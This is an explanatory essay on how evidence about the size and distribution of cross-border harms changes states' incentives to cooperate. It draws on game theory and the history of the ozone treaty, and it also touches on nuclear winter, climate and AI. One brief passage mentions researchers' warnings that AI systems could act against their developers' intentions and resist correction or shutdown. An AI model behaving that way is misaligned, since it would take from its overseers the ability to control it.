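# How evidence about who bears a harm changes what states will do: ozone, nuclear winter, climate and AI

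## What does it mean for a harm to fall on every state?

Governments rely on scientists to warn them of dangers that cross borders, such as polluted air, a thinning ozone layer or the aftermath of a large war. A government may learn from this research that the damage will be twice what earlier studies estimated, or that the damage will reach its own country as well as its neighbours or enemies. Intuitively, news about who will suffer should change what states do more than news about how much damage to expect, especially when it shows that the states causing the harm cannot escape it.

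Both discoveries matter to a purely self-interested government only if they change its state's own harm, which is the total harm multiplied by that state's share. Suppose a pollutant does 100 units of damage a year across ten states, and one of them, a large polluter, bears 5 percent of it, or 5 units. Its own harm rises to 10 units if new measurements double the total, and to 20 if they leave the total unchanged but show that it bears 20 percent.

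Average harm, meaning the total divided by the number of states or people regardless of who suffers it, can fail to show this. In the example, it stays at 10 per state when the polluter's share quadruples. A state that bears none of the damage also has no selfish reason to care if the total, and with it the average, doubles.

### Four meanings of "universal"

People who call a danger universal often run together four claims that can come apart.

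Saying that a harm falls on every state may mean only that it reaches every state. Some states may still suffer more than others, and those causing the harm may suffer little. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, a survey of game-theoretic research on environmental treaties, gives the example of British sulphur emissions. Much of the sulphur drifts to the European continent, particularly the Nordic countries, so Britain suffers less from the acid rain it helps to cause.

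A separate claim is that the states causing the harm are among its victims. This can be true even of a local harm. For example, two countries that poison a lake they share hurt themselves and perhaps nobody else.

A harm may reach every country and still leave some able to protect themselves, if they can afford sea walls, medicine or shelters. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares advanced AI to candles in a house that may be extremely flammable, and adds that a worried tenant could move out, whereas nobody can leave the planet.

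Last, people may mean that no state expects to gain. Finus mentions studies that conclude Russia may benefit from global warming, because land too cold for crops today could become farmland. Russia would be as exposed to climate change as any other state, but might still gain overall.

A harm is universal if it reaches every state, including those that cause it, even if it affects some more than others. A harm is non-excludable if a state cannot protect itself from it at an acceptable cost. Someone could still gain under either definition, so whether anyone expects to gain has to be checked case by case.

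### Public goods and public bads

The word "non-excludable" comes from economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, a public good is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light. National defence is the standard example within one country, and measures against climate change are a global example.

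A public bad is the opposite of a public good. It is a harm that people cannot opt out of, and one person's suffering from it does not reduce the harm to others. Pollution is also the textbook example of a negative externality, an unwanted effect on people who took no part in the transaction that produced it.

Excludability is a matter of degree and can change. Radio broadcasts used to be a public good because stations had no easy way to stop anyone from tuning in, but digital technology made this easy. The same must be true of harms, because whether a state can shield itself depends on the cost of protection and the technology available. A harm that is non-excludable in one decade may become excludable in the next, or remain non-excludable only for poor states.

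Preventing a public bad is itself a public good. Any state that cuts its pollution bears an abatement cost, which is whatever it gives up by reducing the harmful activity, but everyone gets the cleaner air. Finus describes two ways for a state to free-ride on the efforts of others. It can stay out of a treaty, or it can join and then break the terms. Either way, it avoids the cost and keeps the benefit. A state outside the treaty may even pollute more than before, since the restraint of others has eased the pressure on it. A government can tax its people to pay for the streetlight, but no such authority exists between countries, so the parties to a treaty have to enforce it themselves.

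### How states rank the outcomes

What a state will do depends on its preference ranking, which is its order of the possible outcomes from best to worst. When two states each decide whether to stop a harmful activity, each state faces four possible outcomes: both stop, only the other stops, only it stops, or neither stops.

A British army memorandum of 1903 comes close to drawing up such a ranking. Jervis (1978) quotes it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a founding article on why states that want peace still arm against one another. The question was whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built alone, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and their positions would not change. The memorandum therefore favoured building.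 Jervis points out that it omitted the possibility that neither side would build, which strongly biased the analysis.

Two rankings matter most for what follows. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on two colleagues in 1950 while working for the RAND Corporation.

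Paying for a public good can take the same form. In this example, two states each value clean air at 100, and the clean-up costs 150. The numbers come from the *Public Goods* entry, where Bob and Sally consider paying for a radio station. If both states pay, they split the bill. In each cell below, State A's result comes first.

| | State B pays | State B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| State A pays | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
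| State A does not pay | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If cleaning the air costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two states, A and B, both would prefer splitting the bill to leaving the air dirty. But if B pays, A gets 100 by holding back and only 25 by contributing half. If B does not pay, A gets 0 by holding back and loses 50 by covering the whole cost. A therefore holds back either way, B reasons identically, and the air stays dirty. The dirty air harms both states equally and neither can escape it, so universal harm is evidently not enough by itself to make states act.

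The other game is the trust dilemma, better known as the stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the rest get nothing. Here is the simplest version, with figures from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* and with stopping the harmful activity in place of hunting the stag.

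| | State B stops | State B continues |
|---|---|---|
| State A stops | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| State A continues | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to stop if B stops, and to continue if B continues. Both states would most like both to stop, and only doubt about each other can prevent that. Jervis's ranking differs slightly from the table, because in his a state would rather be the only one armed than have everybody armed. Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, treats such close variants as the same game because they raise the same question of trust.

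Doubt can still do a lot of damage. A hunter may fear that his neighbour has misunderstood the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the party. If he voices this suspicion, he makes the others more likely to abandon the hunt. Jervis adds that states, unlike the hunters, must also worry about later changes of mind, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a state content with an agreement today may not be content with it later.

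The practical difference between the games is what it takes to get out of them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which applies the term "trust dilemma" to AI, observes that inspections do not change what either side wants and only give each side confidence about the other. That confidence can be enough in a trust dilemma, but it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a state that knows its rival has stopped will still prefer to continue. The difference is smaller if the states expect to face the same choice repeatedly, since each then has something to lose by cheating.

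Not every problem fits one of these two tables. Conitzer considers a case in which either of two players may set off a risk that harms both equally. He finds that it can be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or neither, depending on how large the risk is and whether two risks add up. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar point about real treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He argues that protecting the ozone layer was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because it stood to gain from cutting its emissions even if no other country did.

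### A strong and a weaker claim

The strong version of the claim that evidence about victims moves states is that the spread of a harm matters more than its size. A modest harm that nobody can escape would change states' conduct more than an enormous one that falls on other people. Perhaps the best argument for this claim comes from the political scientist Nathan Sears, whom Katzke and Futerman quote. States cannot exist without people, so a threat to humanity's existence also threatens every nation's survival, and a state that puts its survival first ought to treat it as such a threat. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise but doubt that the conclusion follows. A state may judge that removing the shared danger would expose it to a more likely one, such as domination by a rival.

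Finus reports a theoretical result that is even more awkward for the strong form. The more countries suffer from a pollutant, the stronger each one's incentive to free-ride. When there are many sufferers, one country's effort or defection changes its own environment only marginally. Economists have called the result a paradox because the gains from cooperation are largest in these cases. The incentive to free-ride should be weaker where a few large states cause most of the harm, since each can make a visible difference through its own restraint.

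The weaker form of the claim is that evidence matters when it shows greater harm to those large states, whose conduct decides the outcome. On this view, the number of states harmed doesn't matter in itself. Proof that a pollutant also damages thirty countries that emit none of it would change little, except through sympathy or pressure, but a great deal might change if it were shown to damage one major emitter more than anyone knew. Sunstein's history fits this version, because he attributes both the success of the ozone treaty and the troubles of the climate treaty negotiated in Kyoto largely to decisions of the United States, which he says were based only on its domestic costs and benefits.

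In principle, one could tell the two forms apart. The polluter in the earlier example, whose own harm is 5, would learn that its harm is 10 if research doubled the estimate of either the total harm or its share. Both discoveries should affect its conduct equally if the weaker form is right, but learning about the share should do more if the strong form is right. Real cases rarely allow this comparison, because new research tends to revise both estimates at once, along with estimates of what prevention would cost.

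Jervis notes that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual vulnerability, so even a sound finding has no effect if nobody in power believes it. "The state" is also a simplification. The models that Finus surveys assume that governments maximise their citizens' welfare, and they leave out the political process within each country. An industry that would have to pay for abatement may well have more influence in that process than citizens who would each be slightly safer.

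### The cases

Ozone depletion is the usual example of successful cooperation between states. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, although ozone loss did not threaten all countries equally.

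In the early 1980s, a group of scientists calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and chill much of the earth, including the attacker's own territory. This effect is called nuclear winter. Whether the finding influenced either superpower is still disputed.

As Sunstein observes, climate change and ozone depletion are both caused by long-lived gases from many countries, and no nation can solve either problem alone. Yet the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty to set emission ceilings for greenhouse gases, bound only industrialised countries, and the United States refused to ratify it.

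The case of AI is still unsettled. Some researchers warn of a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Analysts disagree about which game the leading states are playing. In a paper for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, while Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to build AI far beyond human ability is a trust dilemma.

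## When does learning who is harmed change what a state prefers?

Suppose ten states all carry on the same harmful activity, such as making a pollutant. Each state's activity gives that state a gain of g = 30 units and does a total harm of h = 100 units across the ten. Let s be the share of that harm that a particular state bears. A state with s = 0.1 loses 10 units from its own activity and 10 from that of each of the other nine.

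If this state stops alone, it gives up g and spares itself s·h, so it will stop alone only if s·h exceeds g. It still suffers its share of the harm from the other nine, which carry on. Under a treaty that binds all ten, it also gives up g but avoids its share of the harm from all ten activities. If the alternative is that nobody stops, it will accept the treaty when 10·s·h exceeds g.

### Size and share

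A state whose gain lies between s·h and 10·s·h faces a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the shares are equal. If all ten states stop, each ends up with 0. If none stops, each ends up with −70, which is a gain of 30 minus 100 of harm. A state that carries on while the other nine stop gets 20, and a state that stops while the other nine carry on gets −90. Carrying on leaves a state 20 better off whatever the others do, so all ten carry on and each ends up with −70 instead of 0.

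Now suppose scientists find that the harm is twice as large. The harm to each state doubles, but s·h rises only from 10 to 20, which is still less than the gain of 30. States have more reason to want a treaty, but their reason to let others stop while they continue is just as clear. The dilemma ends only when h passes 300. At 400, a state's own activity costs it 40 and gains it 30, so it stops without waiting for the others. A government may therefore ignore one report and act on the next, even though each doubled the estimate.

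News about shares can have the same effect while h stays at 100.

| Share of the harm | Own loss from its own activity | Own loss from all ten | Choice when h = 100 | Accepts a treaty once h exceeds | Stops alone once h exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 400 | Stops alone | 7.5 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | Prisoner's dilemma | 30 | 300 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 20 | Refuses the treaty | 150 | 1,500 |
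| 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuses the treaty | Never | Never |
| −0.05 | −5 | −50 | Opposes any treaty | Never | Never |

A state with a share of 0.02 refuses the treaty because it would give up 30 to avoid a loss of 20. It still wants the other nine to sign, since that would reduce its loss by 18 without it giving up anything, so it has no reason to obstruct the negotiations. A state with a negative share gains from the pollution, as Russia might from global warming, so it does have a reason to obstruct them. At a share of −0.05, it would lose 45 if the other nine signed.

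For any state with a positive share, only the product of the harm's size and the state's share matters, as in the weaker form of the claim about victims. The strong form has some support at the bottom of the table, where shares are zero or negative. Raising the estimate of h will never win over a state that bears none of the harm, and it makes a state that profits from the harm more hostile. These states will change their minds only if they learn something about who suffers.

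If nobody gains from the harm, the shares add up to 1, so a finding only about how the harm is distributed must lower one state's share whenever it raises another's. At h = 100, no more than three of the ten states can have shares above 0.3, so such findings could persuade at most three to stop on their own. A large enough h would persuade all ten. Findings about distribution can also reduce support for a treaty. If ten states that had expected equal shares learn that four of them bear 0.22 each and the other six 0.02 each, the six will refuse a treaty they would have accepted before.

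In practice, finding a new victim usually raises the estimate of total harm. Suppose the others lose 100 from each state's activity, and a state that everyone thought safe turns out to lose 40. Then h is 140, the new victim's share is about 0.29, and it stops alone, even though the others still lose 100. News that the states causing a harm cannot escape it often raises the estimate in this way.

All of this assumes that the harms from different states add up, which may not be true of a shared AI disaster that any one developer could cause. It also assumes that states cannot protect themselves.

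### A state that can protect itself

Suppose a state can buy complete protection at a cost of k, perhaps by building sea walls or shelters. It will never lose more than k, because it can pay for protection instead of suffering the harm.

Let k be 20 and the shares equal. If nobody stops, the state collects its gain of 30, pays 20 for protection and has 10 left. A treaty would leave it with 0, so it refuses, whether h is 400 or 4,000. Whenever protection costs less than the activity brings in, increasing the harm doesn't change the state's choice. In the model, then, an "acceptable cost" in the definition of non-excludable harm is one lower than g, what the state would lose by stopping.

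More expensive protection can make a state that was willing to stop alone wait for all the others to stop. Let k be 50 and h be 400, a level at which an unprotected state would stop alone. If nobody stops, the state buys protection and ends up with −20. If it alone stops, it still needs protection from the other nine and ends up with −50. If the other nine stop and it carries on, it goes without protection, because its own activity does it 40 of harm, less than the 50 that protection costs, and it ends up with −10. If all ten stop, it ends up with 0. The state now faces a trust dilemma, since it does best to stop if all the others stop and to carry on if none do.

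These results depend on the protection being complete. If a tenth of the harm gets through, a state that has paid 20 still loses 20 + h/10 when nobody stops, so the size of the harm matters again and the state will accept a treaty once h exceeds 100. Evidence that sea walls leak or that shelters run out of food could therefore change a state's position even if estimates of the total harm and of who is exposed to it stayed the same.

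### Why ignorance might help

Some economists have argued that countries may stop cooperating once they learn which of them will suffer. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, assume that coalitions form more easily among similar countries. Countries are more alike before they know how a problem will affect each of them, so a treaty is more likely to succeed the sooner they negotiate it. On this argument, better scientific information may leave the world worse off.

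Others had already made a similar argument without the formal model. In a later paper with the same main title, *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo credit Young (1994) with the argument that states agree more easily when they don't know who will gain and who will lose, and they cite Helm (1998) for a two-player illustration. They trace the phrase "veil of uncertainty" to Brennan and Buchanan (1985).

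Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, sets out a version of Na and Shin's model in which the shares again add up to 1. This time a state chooses how much to cut its pollution instead of simply stopping or carrying on. If it cuts by x and all states together cut by X, its result is

s·X − x²/2.

The benefit grows in proportion to the total cut, while each further unit of a state's own cut costs more than the last. A state acting alone cuts until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that state, so its cut, x, equals its own share. Treaty members cut until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to all of them together, so each member's cut equals the sum of their shares.

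In this example, three states have shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the proportions that Finus and Pintassilgo use. Before the research is done, no state knows which share it will have, and each expects the average of 1/3. The table shows the formula's results, multiplied by 72 to give whole numbers.

| | All three cooperate | This state leaves and the other two cooperate | Nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
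| Any state, before learning | 36 | 36 | 20 |
| Share of 1/2 | 72 | 45 | 27 |
| Share of 1/3 | 36 | 36 | 20 |
| Share of 1/6 | 0 | 21 | 11 |

Before learning, a state does as well inside the treaty as outside it, and Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent state joins, so all three cooperate. The states then learn their correct shares of the harm from research, while the total harm stays the same. The state with a share of 1/6 now gets 0 if it stays and 21 if it leaves, so it leaves. The other two don't keep a treaty either, because the state with a share of 1/3 would get 19 in a treaty of two and 20 with no treaty. The three states' combined result falls from 108 to 58.

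Finus and Pintassilgo find another disadvantage to learning who is harmed. When states know this and act alone, those that suffer most make large, expensive cuts while the rest leave cheap ones undone. Before learning, all states expect the same harm and make equal cuts, so the same total reduction costs less. Without cooperation, the states' results therefore add up to 60 before learning and 58 afterwards.

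This is only a weak reason to worry about scientists finding out who will suffer. The three-state treaty depends on a tie, since each state gets exactly 36 whether it stays or leaves. Learning also does only modest damage when there are more states. With four or more, Finus and Pintassilgo find that three states cooperate if nobody knows the shares, and that the two with the most to gain cooperate if everybody does. In a world of ten states, seven would stay out of the treaty even if nobody knew the shares, and eight would stay out if everybody did.

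The limit varies with the problem and is not always three countries. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in a linear prisoner's dilemma with many players, but three countries may be too many for one problem and 200 may count as small for another.

The effect of learning also depends heavily on what states learn. Finus and Pintassilgo also consider states that know they will all suffer equally but don't know how much. They call this uncertainty about the level of benefits and take the case from Kolstad's 2007 paper, *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements*. The treaty has three members whether or not states learn how much they will suffer, but learning raises every state's expected result because no state cuts too much or too little by mistake. In these models,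 then, learning the size of a harm helps, while learning its distribution hurts unless states can pay one another. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that evidence about victims is the more useful kind.

Na and Shin's states begin by expecting to be alike and then discover that they differ. A finding that a harm is universal may do the opposite. Suppose the three states had believed that their shares were 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and research then showed that each would bear a third. By the same arithmetic, a treaty that had been impossible would become possible, if only by a tie. In the model, the effect of news depends on whether it makes states more alike or less, and evidence that nobody can escape the harm could well make them more alike.

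The theory also requires all states to hold the same expectations, so that none suspects it will be harmed less than the others. A government that already suspects it will be among the winners is not behind a veil, even if scientists have yet to publish their findings. Members must also stay in the treaty once they learn their shares. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, a treaty of three forms even if states learn their shares after joining but before deciding how much to cut, but only because no state can withdraw at that point. In the three-state example, the state with the smallest share would then get 0 inside the treaty, when it could get 21 outside.

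Fujita challenges the result by changing the assumption about what the remaining members do when one state leaves. In the calculations above, they continue to cooperate, which makes leaving attractive. Fujita assumes instead that the whole treaty lapses and every state goes back to acting alone. He shows that an agreement among all states can then hold, however many there are, both before and after learning, although after learning it needs side payments. He concludes that the timing of the research makes little difference.

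That conclusion depends on a threat that the members might not carry out, since abandoning the treaty would hurt them too. Finus notes in his survey that a punishment is credible only if it doesn't leave the states that impose it worse off. Otherwise, the offender can propose that they forgo the punishment and resume cooperation, and they have good reason to agree.

Treaties can partly achieve this with a minimum participation rule, which means they take effect only once enough states have joined. Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, report that such a rule brings in every country in models where countries are identical. Where countries differ, one with enough bargaining power can still stay outside and benefit from the others' efforts.

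### Paying states to join

Na and Shin did not consider side payments, and Fujita traces their result to this omission. In the three-state example, the state with a share of 1/2 gets 72 inside the treaty and 45 outside, so it can afford to pay up to 27 to preserve the treaty. The state with a share of 1/6 needs at least 21 to stay. Any payment between those amounts would prevent the treaty from collapsing after the research.

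McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, shows that, in general, a coalition is stable when its members' combined payoff exceeds the sum of what each could get by leaving. In the example, the treaty is worth 108 to the three states together, and they could get 21, 36 and 45 by leaving, a total of 102. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, describe a way to divide the money in which each member first receives what it would have had outside, and the members then share the remainder, here 6. If nothing remains, no payments among the members can hold the coalition together.

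*Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* compares several sharing rules numerically and finds that a scheme designed around countries' temptation to leave the agreement succeeds where standard formulas from bargaining theory fail, though such a scheme is not the obvious choice.

The ten-state model suggests that payments can work better when the harm falls mainly on one state than when it is spread over many, even though spreading it gives more states a reason to contribute. Let h be 100 again, and suppose one state bears 0.82 of the harm while the other nine bear 0.02 each. Compared with nobody stopping, a full treaty brings the large victim 790. Each of the others loses 10 by joining and would gain 18 by staying out while the rest stopped, so each will join for a little over 28. Nine such payments cost about 252 and leave the large victim with about 538.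 If it left, the treaty would collapse, because each state's activity does the nine small victims only 18 of harm in total, which is less than the cost of stopping. The large victim would then stop alone and gain only 52, so it does better to stay and pay.

If four states bear 0.22 each and six bear 0.02 each, the four could cover the six states' losses by paying 60 in total, or 15 each, and still gain 175 apiece. All ten would sign if the only alternative were no treaty. But any one of the four could leave and gain 198 if the other nine still stopped. Keeping every state from leaving would take gains of 900 in total, and the treaty is worth only 700 to the ten together, so no way of dividing the gains would keep them all in. Payments can win over states that have little to gain from a treaty, but they can't stop free-riding among those that have a lot to gain.

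Barrett argued in *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) that strong inequality makes side payments effective. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge explain his reasoning in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (2008). When countries are very unequal, some are sure to stay out of any treaty that offers no payments. Their position commits them to staying out as firmly as a public vow would, so the countries that want the treaty know they will have to pay. According to Fujita, Barrett considered his theory consistent with the history of the ozone treaty, which developing countries received money to join.

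Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge examine the limits of the argument in a model with two types of country. With identical countries, the model never produces a treaty of more than three members. If countries differ only in their abatement costs, payments do little to increase membership. As more low-cost countries join, each has a stronger incentive to leave, and the money available to keep them doesn't grow enough to match. If countries differ in how much harm they suffer, the number of members that payments can secure rises with the difference, and a treaty with very many members becomes possible. The payments always come from one or two countries that suffer heavily.

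Fujita's examples with four states show the same pattern. When their shares of the harm are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a full treaty is worth 2, but the amounts each state could get by leaving alone add up to 2.25. With shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, those amounts add up to only 1.95, so suitable payments hold the treaty together. In his most extreme case, one country bears all the harm, and a treaty among any number of states is stable. Finus and Pintassilgo also find that inequality becomes an advantage when they allow payments. With ten or more states, the expected combined result is then higher if everyone knows who will suffer than if nobody does. With four to nine states, it is still higher if nobody knows.

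These results suggest that states will act on some harms that do not reach everyone. A harm that falls almost entirely on one rich state may be easier to stop than one that falls equally on ten, because that state will pay for the solution itself and cannot hope that somebody else will. In such a case, the most helpful finding would be that one wealthy country suffers far more than anyone had thought. Finus and McGinty show that all states may cooperate even without payments when those that benefit most from abatement can also do it most cheaply.

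The mathematics assumes that the victim can afford to pay and that the other states will believe its promises. A small island state might bear 0.82 of a harm and have nothing to offer. A second large victim also complicates matters. If two states each bear 0.42 of the harm and the other eight bear 0.02 each, either large victim would do better to pay the eight by itself than to let nobody pay, ending up with 166 rather than 54. But it would have 390 if the other large victim paid, so both may hold out for a long time, each hoping that the other will give in first. Finus notes in his survey that compensation generally suffers from free-riding just as abatement does.

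States that gain from the harm need larger payments to join a treaty, and the amount depends on what happens if they refuse. A state with a share of −0.05 loses 80 under a full treaty, because it gives up both its gain from the harm and the benefits of polluting. If its refusal would prevent the treaty, it can demand at least 80. If the other nine states would go ahead regardless, it loses 45 even if it refuses, so a payment of 35 is enough for it to join.

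The prospect of payment can also change how countries behave. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge cite a 1997 model by Hoel and Schneider in which countries that expect a payment become less willing to join a treaty without one, so the treaty ends up smaller than if payments had been impossible. They attribute this to how the model represents the social pressure to join, so it may not hold generally, but it is easy to see why a country would hold out for payment.

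*Side Payments in World Politics* argues that side payments between governments work only if they are credible. This requires binding agreements, and it is unclear who could enforce these between states. Governments that care about a problem may also oppose a common fund to deal with it. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding global public goods*, argue that even environmentally aware donor countries have incentives to oppose multilateral climate finance, and that these incentives played an important part in the negotiations at Cancún in 2010 and Durban in 2011.

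Payments also give a state a reason to play down its own harm, since the states that suffer most pay and those that seem indifferent are paid. Bargaining can have this effect even when no one lies. Wangler and colleagues describe a 2005 model by Buchholz and co-authors in which voters in two countries choose the governments that will negotiate over pollution and payments. In each country, the decisive voter prefers a government that cares less about the environment than the voter does, because it will drive a harder bargain. When a treaty is in prospect, voters choose governments that care even less than those they would have chosen without one. Even if research convinces a country's people that they will suffer, they may still choose a government that negotiates as if they won't.

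## How did evidence about who would be harmed affect the ozone negotiations?

Between 1974 and 1992, scientists repeatedly revised their account of where the ozone layer was thinning, and governments tightened their controls on CFCs in several steps. Comparing the dates of these changes gives a rough test of whether evidence about who would be harmed affects what states do.

| Evidence | Where it placed the loss | Decisions that followed |
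|---|---|---|
| 1974: Rowland and Molina explain how CFCs could destroy ozone | Nowhere yet, since the loss was only a prediction | 1978: the United States bans most CFC spray cans |
| 1985: British scientists report the ozone hole | Antarctica | September 1987: governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves CFCs by 1998 |
| March 1988: the Ozone Trends Panel, a group that NASA set up, reports | Populated northern latitudes | March 1988: DuPont pledges to stop making CFCs. 1990: governments meeting in London agree to end them by 2000 |
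| 1991–92: NASA finds larger losses over the United States and signs of danger in the Arctic | The United States and perhaps the far north | 1992: governments meeting in Copenhagen bring the date forward to 1996 |

The timing of the Montreal Protocol weakens the claim that evidence about who bears a harm changes what states do. Signing it was governments' most important decision, and they did so six months before the Ozone Trends Panel reported. At that time, the only dramatic ozone loss that anyone had firmly established was over Antarctica, where almost no one lives. The claim seems to have support because the rules became stricter as losses came closer to the industrial countries that made most CFCs.

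### A predicted harm

CFCs became popular as coolants because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. They can circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting with other chemicals, as NASA explains in *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*. In the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The gases last long enough for winds to spread them around the world, so a country that stops using them protects the ozone above its own territory no more than the ozone above other countries.

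When Rowland and Molina described this process in 1974, scientists had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer. Sunstein cites a 1971 estimate that each 1 percent of ozone lost would cause another 7,000 cases a year. Americans could therefore expect from the start to be among the victims. They were also the main contributors to the problem, since the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. Theory predicts that a state in this position will act early.

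Nobody had yet measured any thinning of the ozone layer, and a senior executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that there was no concrete evidence for the theory. Consumers still soon cut their demand for spray cans by more than half. Sunstein suggests they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans requires little sacrifice. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it might reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger the public. The agency banned CFCs in nonessential sprays the following year, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 percent.

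European governments had the same science and mostly settled for voluntary codes. They considered the evidence too speculative to justify the cost, the public took little interest, and industry warned that tens of thousands of jobs were at risk. As American emissions fell, Europe became the larger source. Nothing in the theory suggested that Europeans would escape the extra skin cancer, so the governments' inaction is hard to explain by a belief that only others would suffer.

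American support for controls also weakened for a while. After Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, the government did little about CFCs for two years. In 1982, members of the American delegation to the international talks said that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. Since 1977, scientists had lowered their predictions of the eventual ozone loss but had not changed their view of who would suffer from it. The smaller estimate of harm may have been enough to reduce the government's interest, though the new president's dislike of regulation is an equally good explanation.

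From 1983 the United States asked other countries to ban CFC sprays. It had already paid for its own ban, so the proposal would cost it almost nothing and would reduce everyone else's emissions. Britain faced a much larger bill, and the talks remained deadlocked through 1984. In 1985 American negotiators began to emphasise a new theory that ozone might suddenly collapse. Europeans accused them of scaremongering.

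### The hole over Antarctica

Later discoveries made that accusation harder to sustain. In 1985 scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported, from measurements at the Halley research station, that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring and had fallen by 40 percent between 1957 and 1984. Before 1979 scientists had never observed fewer than 220 Dobson units, the unit for the amount of ozone overhead. According to NASA, the annual low was 194 in 1979, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. By 1987 the area of severe thinning was as large as the United States.

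The ozone hole showed that ozone could disappear much faster than the models had predicted. This made a catastrophe elsewhere more plausible, although the hole itself did not raise anybody's risk of skin cancer in Washington or London. It also gave the public a memorable image. Sunstein quotes a history of British policy according to which the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations.

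The Antarctic ozone hole fits the strong claim poorly, because it was mainly evidence of how bad the harm might get rather than who would suffer it. It fits the weaker claim better, provided that governments inferred that the same thing could happen over their own cities. They would then have learned something about the harm to themselves, even though the measurements came from Antarctica.

Governments made this inference before scientists had fully justified it. When the negotiators met in Montreal, researchers were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. The negotiators did have a detailed assessment from 1986, in which NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and others concluded that continued growth in CFC use would lead to large ozone losses. The Ozone Trends Panel's report came too late to influence the treaty, although Sunstein lists it among the conclusions that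 prepared the way for it. The panel announced its results on March 15, 1988, the day after the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, so not even American ratification can have depended on them.

More than sixty countries attended the final meeting, which opened on September 8, 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent, and the Europeans had proposed a freeze. They compromised on halving CFCs by 1998 and freezing the three main halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Scientific work at the time suggested that halving CFCs would leave only minimal ozone loss.

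The negotiators included a procedure for adjusting the limits without the consent of every party. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* (2008), cites this procedure as a sign of how uncertain the science still was. The procedure later allowed the parties to tighten the limits in response to new evidence without another full round of signatures and ratifications.

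### What the United States expected to gain

American officials were divided during 1987. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the cost of regulations, doubted the case for aggressive controls, while EPA favoured them. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. Sunstein attributes the outcome to economists having shown how much the United States itself stood to gain. He reproduces these EPA figures from a book by Barrett.

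| Billions of 1985 dollars | Montreal Protocol | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Sunstein concludes from these numbers that the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Its benefits from acting alone were about 65 times its costs, and with a treaty they were about 170 times its costs.

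Almost all of the projected benefit of controlling CFCs came from better health. Without controls, EPA projected more than five million additional skin cancer deaths in the United States by 2165 and more than 25 million additional cataracts. If the world halved its CFC use, EPA projected 200,000 additional deaths and two million additional cataracts. The forecasts of ozone loss show why the treaty was worth much more than acting alone.

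| Projected ozone loss | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

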